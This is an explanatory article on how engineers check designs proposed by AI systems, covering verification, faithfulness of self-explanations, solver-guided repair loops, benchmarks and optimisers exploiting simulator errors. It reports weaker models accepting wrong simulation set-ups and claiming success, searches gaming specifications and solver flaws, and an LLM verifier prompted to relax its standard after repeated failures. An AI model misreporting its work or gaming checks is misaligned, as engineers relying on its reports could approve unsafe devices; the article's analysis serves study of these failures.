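# Checking engineering designs proposed by AI: verification, self-explanation and stepwise justification

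## AI-proposed designs and what it means to check one

An engineering design is a description of a device complete enough to build from, such as the dimensions of a beam, the layout of a circuit board or the source code of a chip. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these descriptions. AI systems now write some of them, for antennas, medical implants, processors and scientific instruments, and engineers have to decide whether to build them. Some of these designs are opaque even to their makers, as Kaushik Sengupta said of his Princeton group's radio chips in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Others come with a fluent written rationale that may or may not be right.

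An engineer who approves a colleague's drawing can question the colleague and usually knows something about their training and past work. An engineer who approves an AI's design has less of this to rely on, so the approval depends more on checking the design.

### Three kinds of AI designer

Most AI designers work with a solver (also called a simulator), a program that computes a design's physical behaviour from equations. Many solvers for solid parts use finite elements. They divide the part into thousands of small blocks and calculate the forces and movements in all of them together.

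In the simplest arrangement, a program varies the numbers that describe a design, a solver computes how each variant behaves, and the program keeps the variants that score better. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes such a search over layouts of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters that detect ripples in spacetime. The search found more than 50 layouts that outperform the planned next generation of detectors under realistic constraints.

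Such searches are slow. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) found that a search using the solver alone took 32 hours and 25.6 million solver calls to reach a set sensitivity on a layout with 169 adjustable parameters. To speed this up, they used inverse design (starting from the wanted behaviour and searching for a shape or circuit that produces it) with a surrogate model (a fast learned approximation of a solver). Their surrogate was a neural network trained on a million random layouts that the solver had scored. Fewer than 5% of these layouts were usable, and the rest failed mostly because too much light fell on some component. An optimiser then followed the network's gradients (the rates at which its predicted score changes with each parameter) towards better layouts. The solver recomputed the layouts that the optimiser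 reached, and they retrained the network on the corrected results. This method reached the same sensitivity in under three and a half hours, with 2.2 million solver calls.

A design that scores well on a learned surrogate must still be checked with the solver, because an optimiser tends to find the inputs on which the surrogate is wrong. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues liken their loop to training on adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a neural network err.

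Language-model agents write the design as text, run engineering software on it, read the results and revise. Some write circuit code. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models improved circuits in the company's Jalapeño chip. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reports that the same models rewrote code for the chipmaker AMD at register-transfer level (RTL), the level at which engineers describe a digital circuit before software turns it into gates. One redesigned multiplier in Jalapeño is about 15% smaller than the old one and needs one clock cycle instead of two.

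Other agents write geometry. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that a balloon expands to hold a blood vessel open. The agent could set about 1650 values of the stent's shape and was allowed fifteen simulations of about two hours each. It lowered the strain in the most heavily bent parts by 32%. Still others carry out design calculations. *RocketAgent* (2026), a paper on the design of rocket thrust chambers, cites a system by Chen and Bao in which language-model agents and conventional program modules together size reinforced-concrete beams to a building code.

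A search produces a list of parameters and a score. A language model usually produces reasons for its design too, so a reviewer has to check the reasons as well as the device.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states in writing what a device must do and under what conditions. Verification is checking that a design meets its specification. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, this means proving that the product can meet each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation is checking that the product meets the real need by serving its intended purpose in its intended environment.

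A steel beam is enough to show how the two come apart. The EngDesign Benchmark Team (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, assembled 101 design tasks for language models, and one of them concerns a beam 1000 mm long and 40 mm wide. It carries two loads of 1000 N, each a quarter of the span from one end, and the model has to choose the thickness. Suppose, to round out the specification, that the beam rests on a support at each end and must sag by no more than 2 mm at the middle. Standard beam theory gives the sag as

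F·a·(3L² − 4a²) / (24·E·I), with I = w·t³/12.

Here F is the size of each load, a is the distance from a support to the nearer load (250 mm), L is the span, E is the stiffness of steel (210,000 MPa), w is the width and t is the thickness. A thickness of 28 mm gives a sag of about 1.9 mm, and the design passes verification.

Now suppose that the loads hang from hooks that slide along the beam, and that users like to push both hooks to the middle. The beam then carries 2000 N at its centre, the formula becomes 2F·L³ / (48·E·I), and the sag is about 2.7 mm. The design fails validation because the specification had the loads in the wrong place, even though the arithmetic was right both times and the design met every written requirement.

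The stent shows the same gap in real work. Its specification limited how much the stent may shorten as it expands. A percentage limit would have let a designer pass by making the stent longer, since the same shortening is then a smaller fraction of the length. Two of three proposals in early trials did lengthen the stent, so Starostina and colleagues wrote the limit as an absolute length. They also ran one of the agent's designs through a fuller model that included crimping, which squeezes the stent onto its balloon. After crimping and release, the redesigned stent was about 12% less strained than the original, but it had needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring parts of it touched. The specification did not limit crimping force, because the simpler model left crimping out, so checking the design against it would not have revealed the increase. Whether 16% matters depends on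 the equipment and on what the stent has to survive.

Engineers also speak of validating solvers, since a computed result is useful only if the model behind it resembles the device. NASA lists the usual sources of error in simulations: unsuitable starting or boundary conditions, badly formulated equations, approximations that matter more than expected, too little geometric detail, and too coarse a resolution. A design can fail validation because its requirements were wrong or because the solver's model didn't match the device.

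### The evidence a checker can have

NASA recognises four methods of verification: analysis, which includes simulation; test, which gathers detailed data from a product or prototype; demonstration, which shows that the product works but gathers little data; and inspection, which is visual examination. For AI-proposed designs, it helps to sort the evidence slightly differently, by what it is based on.

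Checking usually starts with a design's computed behaviour. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 design a satellite-navigation antenna with its amplifier on a single circuit board, from one written specification. They then compared each requirement with its simulated value. The antenna needed a gain of at least 3 dBic (decibels relative to an ideal circularly polarised antenna) and reached 5.15 dBic. The amplifier had to add less than 1 dB of noise and added 0.77 dB. A circuit simulation took two or three seconds, so the agent could make hundreds of attempts. These figures are all computed, though, and the team had not yet built the board.

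Measured behaviour comes from a physical device, so it does not depend on anyone's model of that device. It costs more than other evidence and covers only the conditions that the testers tried. OpenAI's circuit changes have this kind of evidence. According to 凤凰网, the company estimates that they cut the area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%, and work on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

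A proof can cover every case at once if the property to be proved has an exact mathematical form, as it does for digital circuits. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. Formal verification, in which a machine checks a mathematical proof that the design has a stated property, can show whether a rewritten multiplier always agrees with the old one. The proof covers only the property that someone stated, so a problem like the beam's can still arise.

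Understanding why a device works is a different sort of evidence, because it often lets someone predict when the device will stop working, including under conditions that nobody has simulated or tested. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* explains the ideas behind layouts that had at first looked unorthodox. Such explanations are not always easy to find, and the standard example of a device that was hard to explain is the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in the 1990s.

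The last kind of evidence is self-explanation, a model's account in words of why it gave an answer or chose a design. It takes very little effort to produce, and on its own it is the weakest evidence here, because a system that misunderstood the problem can describe its work as confidently as one that understood it. When Starostina and colleagues asked six language models to set up their own simulation of a bar whose best shape was already known, the weakest models accepted set-ups that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. A self-explanation is more useful as a guide to what to compute or measure next.

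### Three questions about an explanation

A reviewer can want three things from a self-explanation: a true account of why the device works, a report of how the model chose the design, and help finding faults. An explanation that provides one of these may not provide the others.

In its summary of its own run, the stent agent attributed the largest gain to "spreading crown bending, not simply thinning struts". Crowns are the bends in the stent's zigzag, wire-like struts. The agent added that longer legs between the crowns had reduced the strain but used up the margin on the stent's final diameter. Because these claims are about the device, a solver can test them without any knowledge of the model. In the record of the run, an early design with much longer legs lowered the strain measure by 15% but broke the limit on the inner diameter, which supports the claim about the legs. Another design,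 which reshaped every crown's edges and changed the links between the rings, lowered the strain measure by 24%. This fits the claim about bending but does not isolate the cause, because the design changed two things at once.

The solver cannot check whether the summary also describes how the agent made its choices. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove a choice, rather than merely sounding plausible. Starostina and colleagues tested what drove the agent's choices by replaying a run up to a certain point and letting the agent continue, sometimes with the real results and sometimes with the same numbers shuffled among similar crowns. Given shuffled results after its opening round, the agent named 18 crowns that it expected to be the most strained in its next designs. Fourteen were among the five worst according to the shuffled numbers, and only one was among the five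 that were actually worst. Later in the run, the agent aimed its corrections at the most strained crowns when it had real results but not when it had shuffled ones, so the results did influence those corrections.

The strain values did not determine every design change. In the later test, the agent's main reinforcement did not follow the shuffled peaks, and the experiment does not show why. When the team gave the model the original stent without the strain table, it proposed the same kind of first change, but about half as large. If the model had attributed that change to the strain table alone, its explanation would have been at best half faithful, even if the engineering was sound. The test had only two continuations for each condition, so it shows a pattern but is too small to establish a rate.

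An accurate description of a design can still be of little use to a reviewer. The antenna agent's first circuit diagram, for example, was complete and correct, with every component on a regular grid and every connection given by a label. Heinrichs and colleagues found it of little use for human review and asked for a conventional drawing with wires. Human reviewers also caught places where the board and the simulation disagreed, such as a junction that the agent had simulated as a crossing but laid out as a tee. Nobody compared how many faults reviewers find with and without the conventional drawing, so how much it helped is unknown.

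For some purposes, the origin of an argument does not matter. Suppose a language model answers the beam task with 28 mm and gives the calculation above as its justification. It may have recalled a similar beam, settled on 28 mm, and produced the calculation afterwards. The calculation would then be a false report of how the model chose its answer, but it would be just as good an argument about the beam, because each line follows from the formula and the stated loads, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Readers likewise accept published mathematical proofs, even though these seldom follow the route by which their authors found the results.

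A valid argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. The faithfulness of the model's explanation still matters for anything the argument leaves out, which for most devices is a lot, since no calculation covers every load, material flaw and habit of use. A reviewer who knew that the model had picked 28 mm only to meet the 2 mm limit would have reason to ask where that limit and those load positions came from. Nothing in the calculation itself, which is correct in every line, would prompt that question.

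## Checking designs with engineering solvers and design codes

Design codes are published rules for structures and are often legally binding. They limit the sag of a beam, the stress in its material and the slenderness of members under compression. An engineer checks a structure by computing its behaviour and comparing each result with the relevant limit. Software can do both steps in seconds, so a language model can propose a structure, receive a list of the limits the structure breaks and try again.

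### A loop that repairs violations

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, built a loop of this kind for beams, trusses and flat frames. The user describes the structure in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into parameters such as span, load, material and section sizes. A finite-element solver computes the stresses and deflections. A checking program then compares them with the design-code limits and lists each violation with its value, the limit and the excess. If there are violations, the model uses the list to revise the parameters.

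Two equations describe the loop:

V = Φ(Ψ(θ))

θₖ₊₁ = LLM(P(θₖ, Vₖ))

θ stands for the design's parameters, Ψ for the solver, Φ for the code checker and V for the list of violations. P is a prompt that describes the current design and what is wrong with it, and k is the round number. The loop ends when V is empty or after ten rounds.

Take a steel beam that spans 6 m, rests on a support at each end (engineers call it simply supported) and carries 20 kN on every metre of its length. The steel has a stiffness E of 200 GPa, and the code limits the sag to the span divided by 250, or 24 mm. The sag at the middle is

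δ = 5·w·L⁴ / (384·E·I),

where w is the load per metre, L is the span and I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Suppose the model first proposes a section with I = 5,000 cm⁴. The solver computes a sag of 33.8 mm, and the checker records that this is 41% over the limit. Sag falls in proportion as I rises, so the beam needs at least 41% more, or about 7,030 cm⁴. If the model now proposes 7,200 cm⁴, the sag is 23.4 mm and the beam passes.

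Luo and colleagues liken the excess to a gradient because it gives the model a direction and a distance. Their sample instruction for excess sag is to deepen the section or raise the material grade, but stronger grades of steel are no stiffer. The loop can recover from this poor advice, because a model that only changed the grade of a steel beam would get the same sag in the next round and could then deepen the section.

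Once a design complies, a second loop tries to improve it. The system scores the design from 0 to 100 on a mixture of safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the model proposes three variants, the solver analyses each one, and the system keeps the best.

Three layers of verification surround these loops. The first tests the solver on ten standard cases, where its results must fall within 1% of textbook formulas or within 2–3% of separate models in ANSYS, a commercial finite-element program. The second checks the structural model before the solver analyses it. A program confirms that the model has nodes, at least one restraint and a load, and the user must then approve a drawing that shows its dimensions, supports and loads. The third layer is the code check.

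### What the compliance rate measures

Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases covering five types of structure, mainly with the language model DeepSeek V4. With the repair loop, 98.6% of the designs complied with the code, compared with 56.8% without it.

| Structure | Cases | Compliant without repair | Compliant with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
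| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

The repair loop seems to account for the higher compliance. A single prompt, a single agent with all the tools, and the full team of agents with the loops switched off all reached 56.8% compliance. On a subset of nine cases, removing only the code-repair step cut compliance from 100% to 71.1%. The main comparison included ten runs of each case, but the settings made the model's first proposals essentially identical, so the evidence amounts to 44 cases rather than 440 independent trials. The paper is also inconsistent about the initial designs. It lists eight of the twelve simply supported beams as undersized at first, yet reports that all twelve passed without repair.

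The repair loop stops when the checker finds no violations, and a run counts as compliant if none remain at the end, so the same checker guides the repairs and scores the result. The 98.6% is the rate at which the system could satisfy this checker within its limit on rounds. That is a real ability, since the model had to turn numerical feedback into better designs, but the figure doesn't measure the checker's own mistakes. If the programmers had left out a clause or mistyped a limit, the model would have repaired its designs to the wrong standard and scored just as high.

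Luo and colleagues recognise this danger in their quality score, which the second loop tries to maximise. As a cross-check, they report figures that do not depend on that score, including the compliance rate, the safety factor and the volume of material. But the compliance rate has the same problem in relation to the first loop. The repaired designs also used 5.8% less material, and their average minimum safety factor (the ratio of capacity to demand in the most critical check) fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. A factor of 6.7 is still generous, but a design with a smaller safety margin depends more on the checker being right.

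An independent check would need either a second program, written from the design code by other people, or engineers who judge the designs without seeing the first checker's results. The comparison with ANSYS provides such a check for the solver. For the code checker, Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

About six runs ended with violations, all in frames with a faulty basic layout. The loop could not fix these frames because it changes only member sizes. Reassuringly, the system marked the designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

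### The right calculation for the wrong beam

Suppose the model misreads the 6 m span as 5 m. The permitted sag becomes 20 mm, and a section with I of about 4,070 cm⁴ passes. On the real span, that beam sags by 41.5 mm against a limit of 24 mm. The required I grows with the cube of the span, so reading the span 17% too short gives the beam 42% less I than it needs.

More rounds of repair would not help, because the solver checks only the model it is given. The user's request does not appear in V = Φ(Ψ(θ)), and the wrong span is already part of θ. The first layer of verification finds nothing because the solver is accurate. The 5 m beam passes the automatic part of the second layer because it has nodes, restraints and a load, and it passes the third because its sag is within the limit for a 5 m beam. The user can catch the mistake only by noticing the span marked on the drawing.

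Luo and colleagues added the drawing so that users could catch errors like this one, such as confusing a span with a total length. In the 44-case tests, however, a script approved every drawing by default, so the 98.6% does not measure how often the model misreads a request or how often users would notice. The team also tested 33 requests with ambiguous, conflicting or missing details. Three failed at first, and all 33 passed after the team fixed the causes. They have not tested the fixes on new requests.

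A reviewer can catch some misreadings with simple arithmetic. The request implies a total load of 20 × 6 = 120 kN, so the forces at the supports must add up to 120 kN. In the solver's output for the 5 m beam, they add up to 100 kN. This check works only if the reviewer calculates the 120 kN from the original request, not from the model's restatement of it.

The evidence that other AI systems can do this review is weak so far. In *MechFoundry* (2026), a study of AI agents that set up analyses of real-world objects, two panels of AI reviewers judged whether each simulation had suitable geometry, boundary conditions (such as supports and loads) and materials. One panel ran Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25 for geometry, 0.23 for boundary conditions and 0.19 for materials, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance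 would produce. Agreement this low means at least one panel was unreliable, but no human engineer graded the simulations, so it is unclear which panel was more accurate.

### Correction without outside feedback

Luo and colleagues rely on a solver because, they argue, language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning. The results they cite are now dated. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to reconsider them without feedback. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues argued that many reported successes at self-correction had depended on impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

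Newer results are more favourable, at least for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer a question, then review and revise the answer without tools or hints. The gains were largest on a type of logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision helped much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score barely changed.

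Engineering design probably includes some parts that a model can easily check by reviewing its own answer and others that it can't. A model can compare the span in its design with the span in the request, or put its numbers back into a beam formula, much as it can check a logic puzzle. It will have more trouble finding the stresses in a three-storey frame by rereading its answer. So self-review may be most useful for catching a misread span, which the solver can't detect. This is a guess, since Stav and colleagues tested no engineering tasks.

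The experiment by Luo and colleagues also leaves the question open, because it compared solver-guided repair only with no repair. The solver's feedback clearly helped, but a model reviewing its own design without the solver's results might have achieved some of the same gain.

### A verifier that relaxes its standard

Some systems use a second language model as the checker. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five language-model agents work on engineering problems such as scheduling power stations and energy storage. One agent writes the problem as a mathematical model in code. Another, the verifier, checks whether the code represents the problem faithfully, and a solver then looks for a solution.

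The verifier's prompt tells it to pass the code by default and fail it only for a "catastrophic" error: the objective points the wrong way, a basic law such as the balance of supply and demand is missing, or the code leaves out a key decision-maker. After six failures in a row, the program adds an instruction to relax the standard, and after nine it adds one to be even more lenient. The prompt also describes removing constraints from an unsolvable problem as a compromise to encourage. These instructions are hard to reconcile with the paper's main text, where Zhou and colleagues call the verifier strict and say that it does not allow fundamental hard constraints to be deleted arbitrarily.

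In one of their own problems, two generators, a wind farm and a storage unit have to meet demand over eight hours. Human experts listed six mandatory constraints for it, including a limit on how fast each generator may change its output. Code without that limit should still pass under the prompt's rules, because it would have the right objective, the energy balance and all the units. The resulting schedule might require a generator to change its output faster than it can.

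The leniency exists because a language model can also reject sound work, for instance when the code expresses a constraint in an unfamiliar way, and the agents could then loop without making progress. But the relaxed standard applies to the problems that have failed most often, which probably include the ones where the code is really wrong. A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first. To interpret a pass, a reviewer needs to know how many failures came before it and which constraints the agents removed along the way.

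If a verifier makes random errors, a pass after repeated attempts is weaker evidence that the work is sound, even if the standard stays the same. For example, if it wrongly accepts faulty code one time in ten, independently each time, the chance that it accepts at least one of six faulty versions is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A solver with fixed limits doesn't have this weakness, because the same design gets the same result every time. In the loop by Luo and colleagues, a beam that passes in round ten has met the same limits as one that passes in round one.

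Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as feasible if it passed executable checks of the numbers and constraints and human experts confirmed it, so their success rates do not rely on the lenient verifier's judgment. EngiAgent with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 34 of 53 problems by this standard and gave an infeasible numerical answer for only one more. The verifier's leniency therefore did little visible harm on this benchmark, and the verifier was useful, since removing it lowered the success rate considerably. However, someone who uses the system on a new problem has the verifier's approval without the experts' confirmation.

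The same experiments show why judging the text alone is a poor substitute for such confirmation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a rival system called DS-Agent produced no feasible solutions, yet its answers averaged 6.6 out of 10 for the quality of their modelling and reasoning. EngiAgent's answers averaged 6.9, and about half of them were feasible.

### How many designs pass

The steel beam in the previous section came from EngDesign, the benchmark in *Toward Engineering AGI*. Many different designs can satisfy the same specification, so the benchmark has no answer key to match. The model returns its reasoning and its design in separate fields. A script runs the design through a suitable simulation and compares the results with the requirements. For a temperature controller in a chemical reactor, for example, the script checks how quickly the temperature settles and how far the system is from instability.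 It outputs a pass or fail, a score out of 100 that gives partial credit, and a log. Each task also has a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that the task can be passed.

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4%, and no model passed any of the analogue circuit tasks. When the team gave o3 the grader's results and let it revise its answers, its pass rate on a subset of 71 tasks rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. The same program supplied the feedback and decided the grade, as in the study by Luo and colleagues. The team also classified the errors in 70 failed answers from a smaller model, o4-mini. Only 9% were computation errors, so a better calculator would have fixed few of them. A third were gaps in engineering knowledge, and a quarter were broken constraints.

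These results are old, and the public leaderboard dates from June 2025. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on 92 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.2 out of 100, GPT-5.2 51.9 and Claude Opus 4.5 48.5. These averages include partial credit, so they are not comparable with o3's pass rate. GPT-5.2 reached 65.4 when it could monitor simulations as they ran and intervene when something went wrong.

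Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which mattered, using the 45 tasks that need the engineering software MATLAB. The full system scored 70.6 with GPT-5.2. It scored 56.5 without live monitoring of the simulation, and 65.0 without the step in which the model judged the finished result and made a new plan. Live monitoring therefore improved the score more than reviewing the result did.

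The most recent models still fail most of the tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and harder benchmark. Its 26 tasks are mostly in optics, such as designing a chip that separates light of different wavelengths into four channels. Agents can test a limited number of candidates. For the final grade, an evaluator that they can neither inspect nor change rebuilds each design and measures it again. This prevents agents from tampering with the grade, but a design can still benefit from errors in the simulation.

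The benchmark reports whether a design is valid separately from whether it passes. A valid design satisfies rules on matters such as geometry, connections and operating limits. To pass, it must also reach at least 95% of every performance target. GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of them passed. The best three models each passed five of the full set of 26 tasks. The experts who wrote the open-ended tasks had to show that a valid design existed, but not that it could meet the targets, so some designs may have failed because the targets were very demanding.

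*SimuVerity* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that build models of engineering systems in the simulation program Simulink. About 69% of the attempts produced a model that ran, and 48% produced one that met the basic engineering requirements.

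## Designs that exploit errors in the simulator

A program that tries thousands of designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones will find good designs, but it will also find designs that its solver overrates. The score of any design x has two parts:

score(x) = merit(x) + error(x)

A design's score combines its merit, which is how well the device would really perform, with the solver's error. A search can raise the score by raising the merit or by finding an error in the design's favour, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. A solver's average accuracy gives little protection, because a search doesn't sample designs evenly. Suppose one design in a million has a large error in its favour. An engineer who tries ten designs will almost certainly never find it, but a program that follows rising scores may be led directly to it.

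Engineers usually test solvers on ordinary designs. Luo and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on ten standard cases. Good results on such cases do not reliably predict a solver's accuracy on a shape that no engineer would draw.

### Solar panels that floated

Flat solar panels miss much of the morning and evening sun. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, a horizontal panel catches barely a third of the sunlight it would catch facing the sun. Bernardi and colleagues showed in 2012 that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect several times more energy from the same roof area. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) tried to improve on these structures with a language model, which repeatedly rewrote the code that generates the panels' geometry. A simulator scored each result by the energy it would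 collect in one June day.

The simulator, which the team adapted from the 2012 group's published code, divides each panel into small cells. At six-minute intervals through the day, it traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun and checks whether another panel blocks it. It then adds up the energy the cells absorb, including energy from light that has bounced once off another panel.

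The first search found structures that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated in mid-air, and light passed underneath. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, identified the problem and proposed a patch. The patched program starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from panel to panel wherever two share a corner. If it can't reach every panel, the design receives a heavy penalty. This rules out floating panels, but a panel attached at only one corner would apparently still pass.

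The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between them were so small that the ray tracer, which has limited numerical precision, failed to register some panels as solid. Light passed through these panels, so they cast no shadow and several panels could collect the same ray. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlaps. They also had to enforce the limits of the permitted box, because some designs had panels outside it, where they avoided shadows.

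The slivers exploited an error in the solver, so a more accurate ray tracer would have removed their advantage. It would not have prevented the floating panels, which arose because the specification didn't require panels to be supported.

After the patches, the gains were modest:

| Structure | Panel area, relative to the base | Daily energy, relative to a flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
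| "High table" found by the search | up to 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube designed by people | 5 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity found by the search | up to 5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted waffle" found by the search | up to 20 | 2.29 |

With the same panel area, the cavity collects 2.9% more energy than the cube. The high table may be more useful, since it collects 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area. The ratios are safer to quote than the absolute energies, because the study reports those in milliwatt-hours, which seems too small a unit for the 20 m wide roof it describes.

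The 2.9% gain comes from the same simulator that the earlier designs had exploited. Brenner and colleagues do not report checking it with a second solver or building a panel. Their model covers only direct sunlight on a single day, and the search could tune its designs to those conditions. Antigravity also found several small mistakes in the 2012 code, including one in how the code calculated refraction after a bounce. Another mistake of that kind could change the result by a few per cent.

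### Stiffness that comes from the mesh

Structural engineers met a similar problem decades ago in topology optimisation, where a program decides which parts of a region to fill with material. The program divides the region into small finite elements, gives each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and searches for the stiffest structure that uses a fixed amount of material. A common method, SIMP, multiplies each element's stiffness by ρᵖ. With p = 3, a half-dense element uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness, so the program tends to make elements nearly full or nearly empty.

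The results often contain checkerboard patches of solid squares that touch only at their corners. A real patch like this would be very weak, because a corner has almost no width to carry force. But the computer model joins neighbouring elements at their corners, and the simplest elements can't represent the sharp local deformation there, so the calculation greatly overestimates the patch's stiffness. According to Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, engineers at first took checkerboards for some sort of optimal microstructure. Studies in 1995 and 1996 then traced them to poor modelling of stiffness.

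Repeating the optimisation on a finer mesh may not remove checkerboards. *HoneyTop90* (2022) shows the same beam optimised on meshes of 90 × 30 and 180 × 60 square elements, with checkerboards in both designs. Refinement can also change the design. In an example from Sigmund and Petersson, 5,400 elements gave a much more detailed structure than 600 did. Adding more and smaller holes generally improves the score, so without a limit on fine detail there may be no best design to converge on as the mesh is refined.

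A finer mesh is more useful for checking a finished design. The engineer keeps the shape fixed, divides each original square into many smaller elements and recomputes the stiffness. If the stiffness drops sharply, much of the original value came from error in the coarser mesh.

Other cures change the elements or restrict the design:

- Elements with eight or nine nodes represent the deformation better but take more computing time. With SIMP they prevent checkerboards only if p is small enough. The limit was 2.29 in one example, below the value of 3 that *HoneyTop90* uses.
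- Hexagonal elements always meet along an edge, so solid elements can't touch only at a corner.
- A filter averages over neighbouring elements. One version averages the sensitivities, which are estimates of how much a change in each element's density would affect the result. It works very well, but Sigmund and Petersson object that its users don't know exactly which mathematical problem they have solved.
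- Limits on the total length of edges, or on how quickly density may vary, rule out very fine patterns. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that suitable restrictions of this kind stop checkerboards from persisting as the mesh becomes finer.

Current software still needs these measures. *STORX* (2026), a MATLAB program for shape and topology optimisation, uses a density filter to enforce a minimum feature size.

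Smoothing the final image hides the pattern from a reviewer but leaves the false stiffness in the score. Sigmund and Petersson advise against it and warn that many commercial programs smooth images automatically.

### How much luck inflates the winner

The score of a search's winner tends to overstate its merit, even when the solver has no major flaw. Suppose N designs have equal merit, and the solver's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The winner is then the design with the largest error in its favor.

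The chance that one error is below z·s is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all N errors are below it is Φ(z)ᴺ. For N = 100, this reaches one half at z = 2.46, so half of all such searches produce a winner overrated by more than 2.46s. The average is slightly higher. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives averages for different values of N, along with a simple upper bound, √(2 ln N):

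| Number of designs, N | Average overrating of the winner | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 3.03s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.72s |

The effect does not depend on the normal distribution or on equal merits. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the winner and b the design with the greatest merit. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, and its merit is no higher, so

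score(w) − merit(w) ≥ score(b) − merit(b).

If the errors average zero for each design, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's average overrating can't be negative.

The effect is smaller when the designs differ in merit, because a clearly better design needs less luck to win. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three designs whose merits are equally spaced. The average overrating is 0.85s when the merits are equal, 0.54s when they are s apart, and 0.07s when they are 3s apart. Their original paper gave 0.22s for a spacing of s because of an error in the simulation.

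Errors that all the designs share also matter less when choosing between them. If a solver overstates every design's stiffness by 5%, the ranking stays the same, although every reported stiffness is wrong.

When merit varies, an engineer can correct for selection by shrinking the scores towards the average. Suppose that merits follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the errors are independent of merit. The scores then have variance τ² + s², and the share that comes from real differences is

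k = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The best estimate of a design's merit is

m + k·(score − m).

With m = 50, τ = 6 and s = 3, k is 0.8. The top score among 1,000 designs would average about 71.7, and the expected merit of that design would be about 67.4. This estimate needs no further correction for choosing the top-scoring design, because it already takes all the scores into account.

Shrinking the scores doesn't change the ranking if s is the same for every design, but it can if some scores are less reliable than others. In the same example, a design that scores 72 with s = 3 has an expected merit of 67.6. A more unusual design that scores 76 with s = 9 has k = 0.31 and an expected merit of 58.

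Ben-Haim asks where the distributions that this method needs would come from. Engineers can estimate τ and s by recomputing a random sample of candidates with a more accurate solver. But the sample will probably miss rare, large errors, so shrinking corrects for ordinary luck much better than for exploits.

The bound, which is only 5.3s for a million designs, helps to tell the two apart. If a solver's errors have a standard deviation of 3%, luck alone would inflate the score of the best of a million equal designs by no more than about 16% on average. The floating solar panels scored nearly 80% higher than the open cube, so ordinary luck is not a plausible explanation. Luck could explain the cavity's gain, which came from a search of 200 candidates. If all 200 had been equal to the cube, independent errors with a standard deviation of about 1% would have been enough to make the best one appear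 2.9% better.

### Surrogates outside their training data

A surrogate adds its own errors to the solver's. Engineers often test a surrogate by comparing its predictions with data withheld from training. The withheld data usually resembles the training data, but an optimised design may not, so the test can miss errors in the surrogate's predictions for that design.

*HFORD* (2026), a paper on components for millimetre-wave chips, describes surrogates that predict withheld data well but lead to designs that miss their targets when an electromagnetic solver checks them. In one example, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is far enough from its predicted position to miss the target.

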